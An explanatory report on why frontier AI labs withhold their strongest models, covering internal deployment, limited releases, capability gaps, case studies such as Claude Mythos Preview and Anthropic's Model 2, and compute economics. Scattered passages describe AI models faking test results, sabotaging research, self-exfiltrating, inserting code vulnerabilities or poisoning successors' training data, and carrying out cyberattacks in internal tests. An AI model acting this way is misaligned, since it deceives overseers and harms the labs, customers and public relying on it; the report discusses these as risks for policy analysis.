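# Why frontier AI labs might keep their strongest models from public release

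## What does it mean to withhold a model, and why does it matter?

Withholding a model means keeping a usable model from public release, temporarily or permanently. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Once a lab has a working model, it can sell access to anyone, sell access only to selected customers, sell a weaker model instead, or keep the model for its own staff.

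A model is in practice a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the lab adjusts during training until the output is useful. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips) that labs also need for experiments. Customers use a model through an app or an API, an interface that takes requests from their software and is billed by usage, and they never hold the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. Release is hard to reverse because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a developer cannot revise its design choices once the weights are public, and the copies are hard to trace.

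Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and competitors can try to distil those large models too. Fast Company Middle East reports an alleged case in which one actor sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out what makes it work so well.

A lab may withhold a model because it costs too much to serve, because competitors could copy it, or because it gives the lab a lead in AI research automation, the use of AI systems to build better ones. The lab may also judge the model dangerous, or a government may order the lab to withhold it.

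### From training to public release

In pretraining, the lab fits the model to a huge body of text and other data, and in post-training it turns the result into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Training produces many versions of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, describes "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards.

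Testing takes place during training and at every later stage. The lab's own teams measure what the model can do and look for bad behaviour, and outsiders may also test it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

Internal deployment begins when staff start using the model for coding, research or other work. The model can then access the company's own systems, so things can go wrong before any customer uses it. Before giving staff at large an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first time it had held such a review before an internal deployment.

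In a limited release, a lab gives a model only to customers or partners it has chosen or vetted. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, under terms that allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic decided against a public release, which makes a model available to any customer who accepts the terms.

The time a model spends at each stage varies considerably. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the internal period at weeks or months before a possible public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also allows for systems that only the developer ever uses.

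The public uses a product, which may contain more than one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes and capabilities with a chat interface, web access and other software. Someone who pays for the product may therefore get some answers from a weaker model than the one advertised.

### Four kinds of withholding

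A model is not withheld just because a lab's staff use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this definition leaves out a great deal, since labs also use models that anyone can buy for sensitive internal work. It instead calls a model "unreleased" when no one, or almost no one, outside the developer has access to it. That is closer to what people mean by withholding, though withholding still covers four rather different practices.

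The mildest form of withholding is an ordinary delay, in which the lab means to sell the model but needs time to test it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) recounts that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. Until the lab releases the model, outsiders may not be able to tell a delay from a permanent decision to withhold it.

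In a limited release, the lab chooses who outside it can use the full model, and most customers get no access. Anthropic chose this approach for Mythos Preview. Limited release can be confused with "restricted" access, a term that Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* uses for any access through a controlled API or hosted interface. That definition would include products that anyone with a credit card can use.

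A lab can also sell a reduced version of a model and keep the full one back. One way is to put safeguards around the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in high-risk fields. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), those safeguards send certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary programming tasks still go to the new model, but a biologist may get the older one even for legitimate work, because Anthropic chose to be "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

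The other way to withhold a model is to sell a smaller one instead. One researcher whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expected labs to train a large base model and distil it into cheaper models for customers. The labs would keep the large model internal because of its cost and the risk that others would distil it. Nobody outside the labs could then use it, even for harmless requests.

Finally, labs train some models that they never intend to sell. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which it had no plans to release. The company told the news site Axios that it routinely trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This may not count as holding back a product. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic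 Risk Report* (2026), thought that Model 2 might be highly specialised for internal tasks, in which case customers may be missing little. He also thought that it might be too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might fear speeding up its rivals.

### Measuring the gap

The internal-public gap is how far a lab's best internal model is ahead of its best public one. It can be measured as a delay in months or as a difference in capability. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in late February 2026, and the public first got a model of that level, Fable 5, in June, about three and a half months later. That delay doesn't measure how much better the staff's model was in the meantime.

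The gap between closed and open-weight models is easier to observe than the gap between withheld and released ones, and researchers have measured it in both time and capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or by 8 index points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

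The gap in points that a given delay creates depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose a lab always releases its models six months after its staff get them. If progress speeds up, the capability gap between what staff and the public can use will widen, even though the delay hasn't changed.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares the dates on which the first closed model and the first open model reached a given benchmark score. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a gap of about 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, the paper put open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private data, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

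For an unreleased model, one of the two dates this method needs is usually missing, because outsiders seldom learn when the model first reached a given score. When figures are published, they can conflict. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress. Yet on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He suspects that the index figure is too low, since Anthropic may not have given an internal tool a full set of general skills. On the research test, the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, higher than its successor, so a difference of four points may mean little, though a lead of twelve is harder to dismiss.

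The size of the gap also depends on the subject. On ordinary coding, there is hardly any gap between buyers of Fable 5 and users of Mythos 5, because both use the same underlying model. On biology questions that the safeguards catch, the public gets Opus 4.8 instead. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise predicts that internal systems will be furthest ahead in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology.

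### The market-discipline argument

Withholding a powerful model is more than a private business matter, because the model can still endanger people other than its buyers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares testing before release with crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the consumer. A powerful AI model can do harm before anyone buys it. Outsiders may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model itself may sabotage research or copy itself off the company's machines in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Taking a model out of use ends some of these dangers, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company stores the weights.

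Withholding matters for a second reason, which concerns incentives. A common and rather comforting argument holds that the market will make AI companies careful:

1. Customers reject AI that misbehaves.
2. Labs need customers.
3. So labs must make their AI behave.

The mechanism is market feedback, the information and pressure that reach a lab through purchases, complaints, cancellations, bad press and lawsuits. If a coding assistant fakes its test results or leaks personal data, its maker loses business and so has a strong reason to fix the problem.

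Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* made an earlier and broader form of the argument, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought that the ability to align AGI, or make it reliably do what its developers intend, could well be what limits its deployment, because people would need to be quite confident that it was safe. Even a company that cared only about winning the race, he argued, should then invest much more in alignment.

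One objection is that customers punish only the faults they can see. A comment under *Want to win the AGI race?* argues that the market gives companies no reason to solve the more speculative safety problems, and that a lab that solves only the problems that would prevent a sale may end up with systems that merely appear safe. The commenter also defends Aschenbrenner's position, saying that governments, public campaigns and perhaps industry standards would add constraints beyond what customers demand. This defence may well be right, but it supports the conclusion by relying on pressures other than the market.

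The argument has a gap even if customers are perfectly informed. Its premises are about the AI that customers use, but its conclusion is about all the AI that labs build. Connecting the two requires another premise, usually unstated, that customers use the strongest model. A weaker premise might be enough. If a lab trains its private and public models by the same methods, fixing what customers complain about could improve both. But that depends on how well training carries over from one model to another, which customers can't check for a model they have never used.

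How much withholding weakens the hidden premise depends on the kind of withholding. An ordinary delay leaves the premise roughly true, with a lag. A safeguarded version such as Fable 5 also leaves it mostly intact, because the public is using the same underlying model outside the blocked subjects. Under a limited release, only a handful of partners can judge the model, and Mythos Preview's partners saw it do only one kind of work. The premise is false for a model like Model 2.

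A withheld model may still affect customers. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model in such a role could insert exploitable vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors, some of which will be sold to customers.

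## Which strong models have labs held back, and for how long?

In July 2025, two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but ordinary customers could not use either of them. The IMO is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six very hard problems worth seven points each. OpenAI used an experimental model, and Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores many lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Each system solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, Engadget reported in *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*.

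*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators confirmed Google's score, marking the solutions by the criteria they use for pupils. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google's systems, which then took two or three days of computing to score 28 points. In 2025 Deep Think worked from the ordinary text and finished within the contest's four and a half hours. Google had trained this version on extra theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about the IMO.

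OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 would come out soon but that OpenAI didn't plan to release a model with gold-level ability at the mathematical olympiad "for many months". A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted his post and concluded that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August but kept the olympiad model internal.

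Later that month, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) used OpenAI's olympiad model as its main example of a widening gap between the models labs have and the ones they sell. Delaney and Acharya considered the case typical, since the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months inside their labs before release. But Altman had called the olympiad model experimental, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was useful for much besides proofs.

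Google promised its system to trusted testers first and then to subscribers. On 1 August 2025, eleven days after announcing the result, it released a lighter version of Deep Think in the Gemini app for subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive individual plan. Google explained in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) that the contest model takes hours to reason about a hard problem, while the lighter version is faster and more practical for daily use. In Google's own tests, the lighter version reached only bronze-medal level on the contest problems. Google gave the full system to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

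Google gave subscribers only the bronze version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for $249.99 a month and with a fixed number of prompts a day. Most readers would take the headline of VentureBeat's *Google releases Olympiad medal-winning Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI publicly* to mean the gold-medal system, though the article explains the difference. On 17 September, Google announced that an advanced Deep Think had reached gold level at the finals of a university programming contest and solved one problem that no human team had solved. Ultra subscribers still had what Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, called a "lightweight version".

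Comparable ability reached the public in stages. In late November 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six 2025 problems when its developers gave it a lot of inference compute. Anyone with enough hardware could then run a gold-level system, about four months after the contest. Google released an updated Deep Think, which it rated at gold level, to its subscribers on 12 February 2026, 206 days after the original announcement. By then the 2025 problems and their solutions had been online for months, so the updated model could have been trained on them, which makes its score weaker evidence than the original model's. OpenAI's delay has no clear end date, because Altman had promised to use the model's techniques in later models rather than to release the model itself.

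### Mathematics from inside the labs in 2026

In 2026 the labs moved from contest problems, which have known answers, to open ones. In September OpenAI announced that an advanced AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI has also published partial results on the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, according to a November Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems.

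In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He also published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. Harrison Dupré (2026) puts the proof at more than 250,000 pages in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

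On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about objects in number theory called class groups. A team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

Of these results, only the Cohen–Lenstra proof came from a model clearly described as internal. Harrison Dupré doesn't say which version of Claude Alpöge used, so it may have been a research version open only to staff or a model that customers could already buy. Her description of OpenAI's model as "advanced" is no more specific. Such models are also hard to date from their results, because a lab may wait to announce a proof. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann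 Problem With Claude* (2026), Alpöge admitted that he had picked a bad time to announce his proof but felt unable to put it off any longer, which suggests that he had already been waiting.

The most obvious reason for a lab to show off a model it isn't selling is publicity. Within about two days of Alpöge's announcement, news outlets in three countries had run the story with Anthropic's name in the headline: ABC News (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026), The Straits Times (*Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle*, 2026), and Deccan Chronicle.

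A lab can get this attention without most of the expense and risk of a release. It pays for the computing needed to solve one problem and doesn't have to serve millions of users. Nobody outside can misuse the model. Competitors see a finished proof but can't question the model at will to copy it, although 250,000 pages is a large sample. The result also advertises upcoming products. Altman did this fairly openly in his post about the olympiad model, where he told readers that they would love GPT-5. Such results presumably help with hiring and raising money too, though that effect is harder to document. They can also cause trouble, as when OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement set off a dispute about who deserved the credit.

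Mathematics suits this kind of display because outsiders can check the answer without access to the model. For example, they can run a Lean proof through a checker, which either accepts or rejects it. If a lab says its internal model is an excellent programmer, outsiders mostly have to take the lab's word for it.

But a correct answer shows little about how the lab got it. The IMO confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, but Luong and Lockhart added that its review did not cover the system, the processes or the underlying model. Outsiders couldn't learn from that confirmation how many attempts had failed or how much compute Google had used. A published proof shows the least that a lab's best system can do. Customers can learn almost nothing from it about how the model behaves, such as whether it fakes test results or ignores instructions, which are the faults that market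 feedback is supposed to discourage.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a lab holding back a general-purpose model, because Anthropic published the dates. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026, and selected partners got access 42 days later, on 7 April.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its employees used the model heavily for coding and generating data during those six weeks and the months that followed. They also used it in model training, security and the safeguards for other products. The company rated it as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. No customer had access to the model, or to any advantage it gave Anthropic, before April, and most had to wait longer.

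Anthropic said it limited the release because of cybersecurity. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic thought defenders should have such a tool first. It wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, had not required it to hold the model back, and that it was developing safeguards for a later model that everyone could use.

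That model, Fable 5, went on general sale on 9 June. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) called the launch a considerable step for a company that had at first judged Mythos too dangerous to release. The public got access to a Mythos-class model 63 days after Anthropic's partners and 105 days after its staff.

Those 105 days are how long the public waited for a model with Mythos Preview's level of ability, since Mythos Preview itself never went on public sale. Fable 5 is a newer model that shares its weights with Mythos 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic told its partners to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. Staff also used the new model extensively before its release, but we don't know when they started, so we can't calculate the delay for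 that model.

It is debatable whether the June launch released the strongest model or only a sibling. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to the older Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic also treated the launch as a release of the underlying model in its risk assessment. When it assessed Mythos Preview, it had excluded dangers that could arise only from use outside the company. For the new model, it added two of these dangers, that the AI might sabotage research at other AI developers and that it might interfere with decisions inside major governments.

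The 9 June release changed little, though, for security researchers outside the partner programme or engineers at rival labs. In Anthropic's tests, the safeguards kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. They also covered work on frontier AI, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, because Anthropic worried about speeding up developers who might take fewer precautions. For most other work, it seems fair to call the model released.

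The first period of general access lasted three days. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended both versions because of a US export-control directive. It kept the two-version arrangement for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out after August.

### Models without a release date

By 15 July 2026, 36 days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's staff again had a better model than the public. The company's August 2026 Risk Report, which describes its models as of that date, identifies the internal Model 2 as the most capable. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, so outsiders learned of Model 2 at least 30 days after staff had it. Anthropic had already disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). It is not clear whether the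 unreleased model was Model 2.

Anthropic's descriptions leave some doubt about how much better Model 2 is. In passages of the Risk Report quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic rated Model 2 better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others, and "overall slightly more capable". Elsewhere in the report, it described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

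Mowshowitz reads too much into that last comparison. He regards the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles, and presumes that Model 2 must be several releases ahead for internal purposes. Anthropic said only that the new jump was smaller than that very big one, so the improvement could be modest.

Anthropic's explanation that Model 2 is just an exploratory version is not wholly convincing, because staff use the model so heavily. It explains why Anthropic trained Model 2, but not why customers can't have a model that the company itself finds so useful. The explanation fits Model 1 well, another internal model described in the report, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and which Anthropic doesn't expect to use widely even inside the company. Anthropic has not ruled out releasing Model 2. Axios reported that the company said it did not "currently"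 have plans to do so. At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of its own next model, Astra, on cybersecurity grounds.

Public models may have caught up with Model 2. One of Anthropic's measures implied that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5. If that is right, Fable 5.1 probably closed most of the gap in general ability. Model 2's lead in AI research looked larger, and it is harder to say whether any public model has matched it there.

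Companies also build internal tools that they never release and that attract little notice. In 2025 Delaney and Acharya pointed to "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google had trained on its own private data and kept for its engineers. Much of its value presumably came from information about Google's code, which would be of little use to most customers and which Google would probably not want to share. A company that keeps such a tool internal may still be willing to sell its strongest general model.

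On 28 October 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its well-known public index of model ability, nine points above Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Only selected users had access to Carbon at the time.

Unlike Model 2, Carbon was available for testing by an outside firm, which could compare it with models on general sale. On 18 November, 21 days after Carbon took first place, Google released a newer model to customers, Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis ranked third overall. Neon is a different model, so its release may not have given customers Carbon's abilities. Two weeks later, the Cohen–Lenstra proof came from yet another version of Gemini 4, so customers who buy "Gemini 4" can't assume that Google's mathematicians are using the same model.

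### The delays in days

At least one of the dates is missing for most of these models. Where a lab announced a result without saying when it first ran the model, the table measures the delay from the announcement, so the true delay is longer.

| Model | First known internal use | Limited release | Public release | Delay | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; Altman said "many months" | Experimental |
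| Gemini Deep Think, gold-medal version | By 21 July 2025 | 1 August 2025, to mathematicians and academics | Lighter version on 1 August 2025; gold-level successor on 12 February 2026 | 11 days to the lighter version, 206 to the successor | Takes hours on a hard problem |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never; Fable 5, a safeguarded successor, on 9 June 2026 | 42 days to partners, 105 to Fable 5 | Cybersecurity skills |
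| Claude Mythos 5 | Before 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Same weights with safeguards, as Fable 5, on 9 June 2026 | Unknown | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | None known | No plans as of August 2026 | No end date | Exploratory version |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown | By 28 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Internal Gemini 4 used for the Cohen–Lenstra proof | By 2 December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

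The delays with known start and end dates are not especially long. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months, longer than the 105 days between Mythos Preview's arrival inside Anthropic and the launch of Fable 5. Delaney and Acharya were right that models spend months inside the labs, but this was normal well before anyone worried about a hidden frontier. Model 2 departs more from past practice, because a lab has publicly disclosed a model that its staff use every day and that it doesn't intend to sell.

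How a lab uses a model during a delay also matters more than how long the delay lasts. OpenAI says it spent GPT-4's six months testing and improving a product. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview during its first 42 days, but employees were already using it to help build other models. A lab that can use a model this way loses less by waiting, since it gets some of the model's benefit without selling it.

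Anthropic takes up so much of the table partly because it publishes so much. It wrote a full system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public, and it revealed more about Model 2 than it had to. A lab that held back a similar model and never mentioned it would not appear in the table. The other large labs also use AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot review of the risks from such agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. The review covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview in the second week, and the public heard about the model three weeks after the review period ended.

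## Does the cost of serving a model give a reason to withhold it?

Google gave subscribers only a lighter version of Deep Think because the gold-medal version was too slow. That slowness also adds to the cost of serving the model, since hours of reasoning use hours of chip time.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips do roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter in use, so a model with twice as many active parameters needs about twice as much computation. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, which makes them cheaper to run than their full size suggests. But the chips still have to hold the whole model in memory, so a very large model needs many chips.

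Longer reasoning multiplies the cost of serving a model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which are often much longer than the answer, and Deep Think generates still more text by following several lines of reasoning in parallel. A model with five times the active parameters that writes four times as many tokens needs about twenty times the compute per answer. Agents use even more compute. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a single prompt can keep an agent working for minutes or hours, and a software engineer can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

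### Marginal cost and opportunity cost

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. The business analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, gives the example of a company that spends $1,000 on a factory and $10 on each widget. It will keep making widgets as long as they sell for more than $10, even if it never earns back the $1,000. Thompson argues that AI companies hardly need to think about marginal cost, because the chips cost so much more than the electricity they use. A company that owns chips will run them all the time, and one more answer costs it little in cash.

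A lab has to consider the opportunity cost of compute, which is what it gives up by using its chips for one purpose instead of another. It can't use an hour of chip time spent on one customer's question to serve another customer or run an experiment.

This reasoning assumes that capacity is fixed. A lab can rent more chips, and then each extra answer does cost it money. Thompson expected Anthropic to do this at great expense. But a lab usually can't arrange a very large block of chips in a few weeks, so it has to plan its next release around roughly the capacity it already has.

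### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute an hour. Its public model needs 1 unit per answer and sells for $1 an answer, while its strongest model needs 5 units. If the lab sells only the public model, it earns $1,000 an hour. The same chips can produce only 200 answers from the strongest model, so the lab has to charge more than $5 for each of them to earn more. In general, if the strongest model needs *k* times as much compute, the lab earns more by selling it when its price is more than *k* times the public model's price.

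| Use of all 1,000 units | Amount produced | Value of each | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 1,000 answers | $1 | $1,000 |
| Strongest model at a low price | 200 answers | $4 | $800 |
| Strongest model at the break-even price | 200 answers | $5 | $1,000 |
| Strongest model at a high price | 200 answers | $8 | $1,600 |
| Internal research | 1,000 units of research | $2 | $2,000 |

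The lab can also divide its chips between the two models. Suppose customers will buy 100 answers an hour from the strongest model at $8 each, and nobody else will pay more than $4. The lab should then spend 500 units on those customers and 500 on the public model, earning $1,300 an hour. The strongest model has a high price and few buyers, but the lab hasn't withheld it.

Comparing cost per answer can also make a strong model look more expensive than it is. If the public model needs six attempts at a job that the strongest model does in one, the strongest model is cheaper, because it uses 5 units for the job and the public model uses 6. Anthropic made a similar argument for Fable 5, which cost twice as much per token as its Opus models. The company told Axios that better performance would give customers a "lower overall cost per task".

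Internal research is a third use for the chips. If the lab values research at $1.20 per unit of compute, research is worth more than serving the public model, which earns $1 per unit, but less than selling answers at $8 each, which earns $1.60 per unit. If the lab values research at more than $1.60 per unit, it is worth more than either kind of sale.

But at that point the lab should also want to stop selling the public model, and should stop selling it first, because it earns the least per unit. So a high value for research can't by itself explain why a lab would sell a weaker model and keep a stronger one. The explanation also requires that customers be unwilling to pay five times as much for the stronger model.

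A lab won't give all its chips to research. It needs revenue to pay for them, and because it will run the most promising experiments first, each additional chip adds less to research. But the balance can shift toward research as AI improves. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, if AI doubles the effective amount of labour, each unit of research compute becomes about 46% more productive.

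### The shortage of spring 2026

Anthropic was very short of compute when it announced Mythos Preview. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic then tightened its usage limits and had frequent outages. Its attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse on at least three occasions, one of which lasted more than a month. Rents for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips, which had been falling, rose sharply. Elon Musk's company xAI was handing over a whole data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

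A public release of Mythos Preview would have added to the load. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page for the programme that gave partners the model, lists a price of $25 per million input tokens (text the customer sends) and $125 per million output tokens (text the model writes). That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, according to LLM Stats. If Mythos Preview also needed five times the compute per token, Anthropic would have earned the same from its chips with either model, but it hasn't disclosed how much compute each model needs. The listed price is also a poor guide to what customers would pay, because Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the participants.

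Thompson suspected that the shortage was one reason Anthropic limited the model to organisations able and willing to pay. The timing fits, and he was surely right that a general release would have made the shortage worse. The free credits fit less well, because a company looking for the highest bidders wouldn't normally give them free usage. Anthropic gave cybersecurity as its reason. The shortage probably made the decision easier, but no direct evidence shows that it was decisive.

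Anthropic provided enough compute for its own employees to use Mythos Preview heavily that spring, while paying customers faced tighter limits on weaker models.

### How companies divide their compute

Microsoft has been unusually open about how it allocates its chips. Its cloud business, Azure, rents computing to other companies and had grown less than investors expected. On an earnings call quoted by Stratechery, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that Microsoft gave its chips first to its own Copilot products, then to research and product development, and then to Azure. She said Azure would have grown by over 40% if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

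So at least one large company, Microsoft, has turned away customers because it had better uses for its chips. But much of its choice was between two groups of buyers, since it also sells Copilot, at higher margins than Azure's. Only the chips it used for research are comparable to a lab's internal use of a model that it doesn't sell.

The figures from frontier labs are less complete. Anthropic estimated that research driven by AI took about 12% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These percentages exclude compute used to serve customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want labs to publish how they divide all their compute and have an auditor check it. In their illustrative disclosure, which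 doesn't describe a particular lab, 19% of compute goes to serving customers and 64% to making models more capable.

Anthropic's finances allow a rough guess at how much of its compute customers use. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter. If Anthropic spent 30 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue, customers used about $5 billion of compute, or half the total. At 20 cents, they used about a third. Both rates are assumptions, but at either one, research would be a major competing use of the chips.

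Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Epoch valued that use at API prices, which is a fair measure of its opportunity cost if paying customers are waiting for the same chips. If the doubling continued, coding agents that took 1% of a lab's compute would take 8% three months later.

### Why a lab might not simply charge more

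A high serving cost justifies a high price, and labs already charge extra for expensive service. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a "fast mode" that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Cost is a reason to withhold a model only if something prevents the lab from charging enough to cover it.

The cost of serving a model can give a lab a reason to withhold it when customers pay a flat rate. In the worked example, a subscriber who switches from the public model to the strongest one uses five times as much compute per answer and pays nothing extra. The lab can limit usage, but a limit low enough to keep demand within its computing capacity may let subscribers use the model very little.

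The launch of Fable 5 allows a fairly clean comparison between subscribers and customers who pay by usage, because Anthropic offered both groups the same model on the same day. API customers and businesses that paid by usage got full access. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost only until 22 June. After that, they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to put Fable back into their plans. Although Anthropic was short of compute, anyone willing to pay by the token could use the model immediately.

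The export-control suspension interrupted that plan, and in July Anthropic changed it. From 20 July, the more expensive Max and Team Premium plans included Fable 5 at half their usage limits. Pro and Team Standard subscribers got a single $100 credit and then had to pay by usage. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) attributed the change to competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, Sol performed about as well for a third of the cost. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training. By November, even Pro subscribers had access to Fable 5.2.

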